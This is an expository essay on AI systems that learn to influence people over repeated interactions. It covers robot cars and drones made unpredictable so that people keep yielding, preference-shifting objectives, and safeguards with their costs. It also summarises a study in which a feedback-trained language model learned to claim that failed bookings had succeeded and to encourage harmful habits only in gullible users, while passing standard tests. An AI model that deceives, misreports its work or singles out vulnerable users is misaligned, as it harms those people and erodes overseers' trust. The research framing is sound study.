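People eventually stop giving way. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had people share a simulated road with a car that earned reward for slowing them down. The car planned each encounter separately, on the assumption that the person would respond in their own best interest. Forty-five people chose online whether to yield or pass, and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a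 roundabout.

By the last encounter, the online participants passed the car significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where few had yielded at first. The ten drivers got significantly further along the road in all three settings. They had learned what the car would do and worked around it. Better driving is unlikely to explain much of the change, because they had practised without the other car until they reached expert scores.

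The researchers' remedy was to make the robot harder to predict. They added a term to its reward:

total reward = task reward + λ · H(b),

where b is the person's belief about whether the robot is trying to avoid collisions, H measures how uncertain that belief is, and λ sets how much the uncertainty counts. H is highest when the person considers both answers equally likely. The paper says openly that such a robot may "mislead" people to maintain its influence.

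Eleven people then carried blocks across a room while a drone flew across their path, 25 times with each of two controllers. One controller always gave way at the same distance. The other was unpredictable, sometimes giving way early and sometimes only when the person was very close. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away, which shows that unpredictability made people yield more. The experiment is weaker evidence that people learn to resist a predictable drone, because that drone did not back away significantly more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight (p = 0.09). The main test also appears to have treated crossings by the same person as independent.

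The 2025 paper went further, with a car that planned for how the driver's reactions would change. Twenty people drove 30 rounds on a highway and 30 at an intersection with this car, and did the same with the original controller and with a version of the original that had random noise added to its movements. The planning car held them back more than the other two did. People also found it harder to predict and felt that they had to change their own driving more. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system shows a sign of intent when it adapts its behaviour to keep its influence over a person, and the planning car's behaviour comes close to this.

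A person's ability to learn an agent's habits thus helps protect them, and an agent that earns reward over a long series of episodes has a reason to weaken that ability. In the recipe game, the person has less of this protection to begin with, because they too lose points in every episode in which they insist on A.

### Drawing out a person's goal

Influence can also be much milder. Ghose and colleagues built a robot that affects how soon a person reveals which meal they are cooking, but doesn't change the meal. In simulation, a meal needed 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. The robot's method added 0.70 steps, while the methods it was compared with added between 7.02 and 11.0.

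The same planner also played hide-and-seek as the seeker, against a hider who benefits from keeping their plan secret. The seeker shows itself so that the hider flees towards a spot where the escape routes divide. It then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. In all four simulated environments, it caught the hider faster than a seeker that explored at random or one that only chased the hider.

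The cooking robot is therefore harmless because of how it uses the information, not how it obtains it. An agent that tests whether its partner will switch recipes also draws out information, which it could use to identify people who give in. The study doesn't show how people feel about such a robot, because its main results come from simulated people and one of the researchers played the human in the trials with physical robots. The paper's discussion of limitations covers people who change their goals or make mistakes, but not whether the robot should tell people what it is doing.

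### When the person's wants change too

The recipe example assumed that the person goes on valuing A at 12. After enough episodes of B, they might come to prefer B. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this. Their version adds θ, which stands for everything in the person's mind that affects how they judge an outcome. The agent's action can change θ as well as the state of the world:

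T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

The person before the change and the person after it may disagree about how good an action was, so there is no single answer. The paper's example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but once they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100.

One way to train the system is to add up Bob's ratings as he gives them:

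Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

Over three steps, showing Bob the material totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. This is the best policy for any period longer than two steps, although Bob would have refused it at the start. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time have an objective much like this one.

Another way is to judge everything by Bob's initial preferences, replacing θt with θ0 in the formula. The system then doesn't influence him. But if Bob already believed in conspiracies when training began, the best policy would be to keep showing him conspiracy content indefinitely, and he might never get the chance to change his mind, a problem the paper calls lock-in.

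Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find a flaw in each. Some reward influence that most people would object to. Others are so restrictive that in many situations the only action they allow is doing nothing. Mathematics alone can't determine which influence is acceptable, because the same numbers can describe cases that people would judge in opposite ways. For example, if Bob were a child who hated piano lessons at first and later loved them, many people would approve of the influence.

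The same doubt applies to a person who finishes a series preferring recipe B. They may have discovered a better dish or got used to the only one that scored points. If asked afterwards whether they were satisfied, they would give the same answer in both cases.

### Language models and the most easily influenced users

The recipe example suggests that an agent will insist only with people who give way. Language models can learn to be selective in the same way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

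In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations with users who wanted approval for a harmful habit, it learned to encourage the habit. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already had safety training.

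The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The background given for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which is a more obvious clue than real users would give.

All the users were simulated, so the study shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how often real people give it. There is some evidence that AI agents can change people's beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives did this, at least briefly, during everyday conversations about advice.

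### The case for influence

Carroll and colleagues (2023) argue that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them, and that many systems are useful only because they do. They therefore object to the view, held by some researchers, that all intentional influence is manipulation, whether or not it is harmful. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises must change what students believe to be useful, and a student can knowingly ask for that influence.

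An agent that always gives way also influences its partner. Sagheb and colleagues note that people may start to drive aggressively around a car that consistently yields. In the recipe game, an agent that always copies its partner gives them no reason to try anything new, even if they would like B better.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to forbid influence altogether, but it doesn't address the argument about reward, which concerns whose interests the influence serves. Suppose one maths program is rewarded for how much students learn and another for how long they use it. Both will change what students do, but only the second earns more reward by keeping them at exercises they have already mastered.

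### Safeguards and their costs

A safeguard should stop the agent from leading people who would be worse off as a result, while still letting it lead people who would benefit. The table shows what the person gets under several safeguards in the earlier ten-episode example. In the last two rows, the person names a recipe before the first episode and the agent makes it in every episode.

| Safeguard | Person values A at 8 | Person values A at 12 |
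|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Agent earns reward for the current episode only | 80 | 120 |
| Agent loses 10 points for changing the person's recipe | 80 | 120 |
| Person chooses, knowing what both recipes are worth to them | 100 | 120 |
| Person chooses without knowing about B | 80 | 120 |

Rewarding the agent only for the current episode removes its reason to sacrifice points now for a later change in the person. This safeguard loses more points in a longer series. With 50 episodes left, the person who values A at 8 would miss 87.5 points. It also doesn't prevent influence that earns reward within the same episode, such as blocking the onions. In the therapy conversations, the model gave only one reply before the user rated it, yet it still learned to encourage harmful habits. Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude that a shorter horizon removes some incentives to influence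 people but can create others.

A ten-point penalty for changing the person is enough to deter the agent over ten episodes, because insisting gains it only 7.5 points. Over 50 episodes, insisting gains it 87.5 points, so the agent would insist despite the penalty. A penalty large enough to deter it would also block helpful changes, because the agent gains the same amount whichever person it plays with.

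The designer must also decide what counts as a change. People learn and change their minds anyway, so a penalty for any departure from how they first played would give the agent a reason to hold them back. One alternative is to compare how they changed with how they would have changed without the agent. But in a two-player game, "without the agent" could mean playing with another agent, with a friend or not at all, and each would have changed the person differently.

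Disclosure addresses covert influence. The agent could tell the person that it insists on B because B earns it more. But a person who knows this still has to choose between B and nothing, so disclosure helps only if they can also refuse. Disclosure may also weaken influence that does some good, since people who could predict the simulated car worked around it. And designers can't disclose what they don't understand, which limits disclosure for policies that a network has learned for itself. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* examines disclosure in conversation, using an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics and measuring whether users' beliefs still shift.

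Letting the person set the convention gives the best results in the table, provided they know what the recipes are worth to them. If they don't, the agent could describe B and let them decide. Deciding when to ask is harder. In an example from the 2024 paper, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. The assistant has to overrule either her earlier instruction or her later one. Designers can ask people in advance how they would like to be influenced, for instance how much time they want to spend on a website next month, but the company running the website may profit from ignoring the answer.

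Hong and colleagues recommend giving the agent proper uncertainty, which would include uncertainty about what people value. Suppose the agent aims to maximise the person's points and believes with probability q that they value A at 12 rather than 8. Making A is then worth 80 + 40q to the person on average, and insisting on B is worth 87.5, so the agent should insist on B only if q is below about 0.19. This directly addresses the mismatch between the reward and what the person wants, but the agent needs evidence of what they want. A person who has given in and now makes B every time looks just like someone who prefers it.

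Finally, researchers can check for after-effects when the series ends by letting the person play with an agent that will follow either recipe. They can then compare the person's choice with the choices of people whose agent never led. A return to recipe A would suggest that the person had only been giving way. Staying with recipe B would be harder to interpret, so it helps to have asked the person beforehand what they wanted.

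Such checks need more people than most studies of these games have had. If an agent mistreats only 2% of people, a study with 25 participants has a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 150 participants. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test results but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though subtler manipulation sometimes remained.
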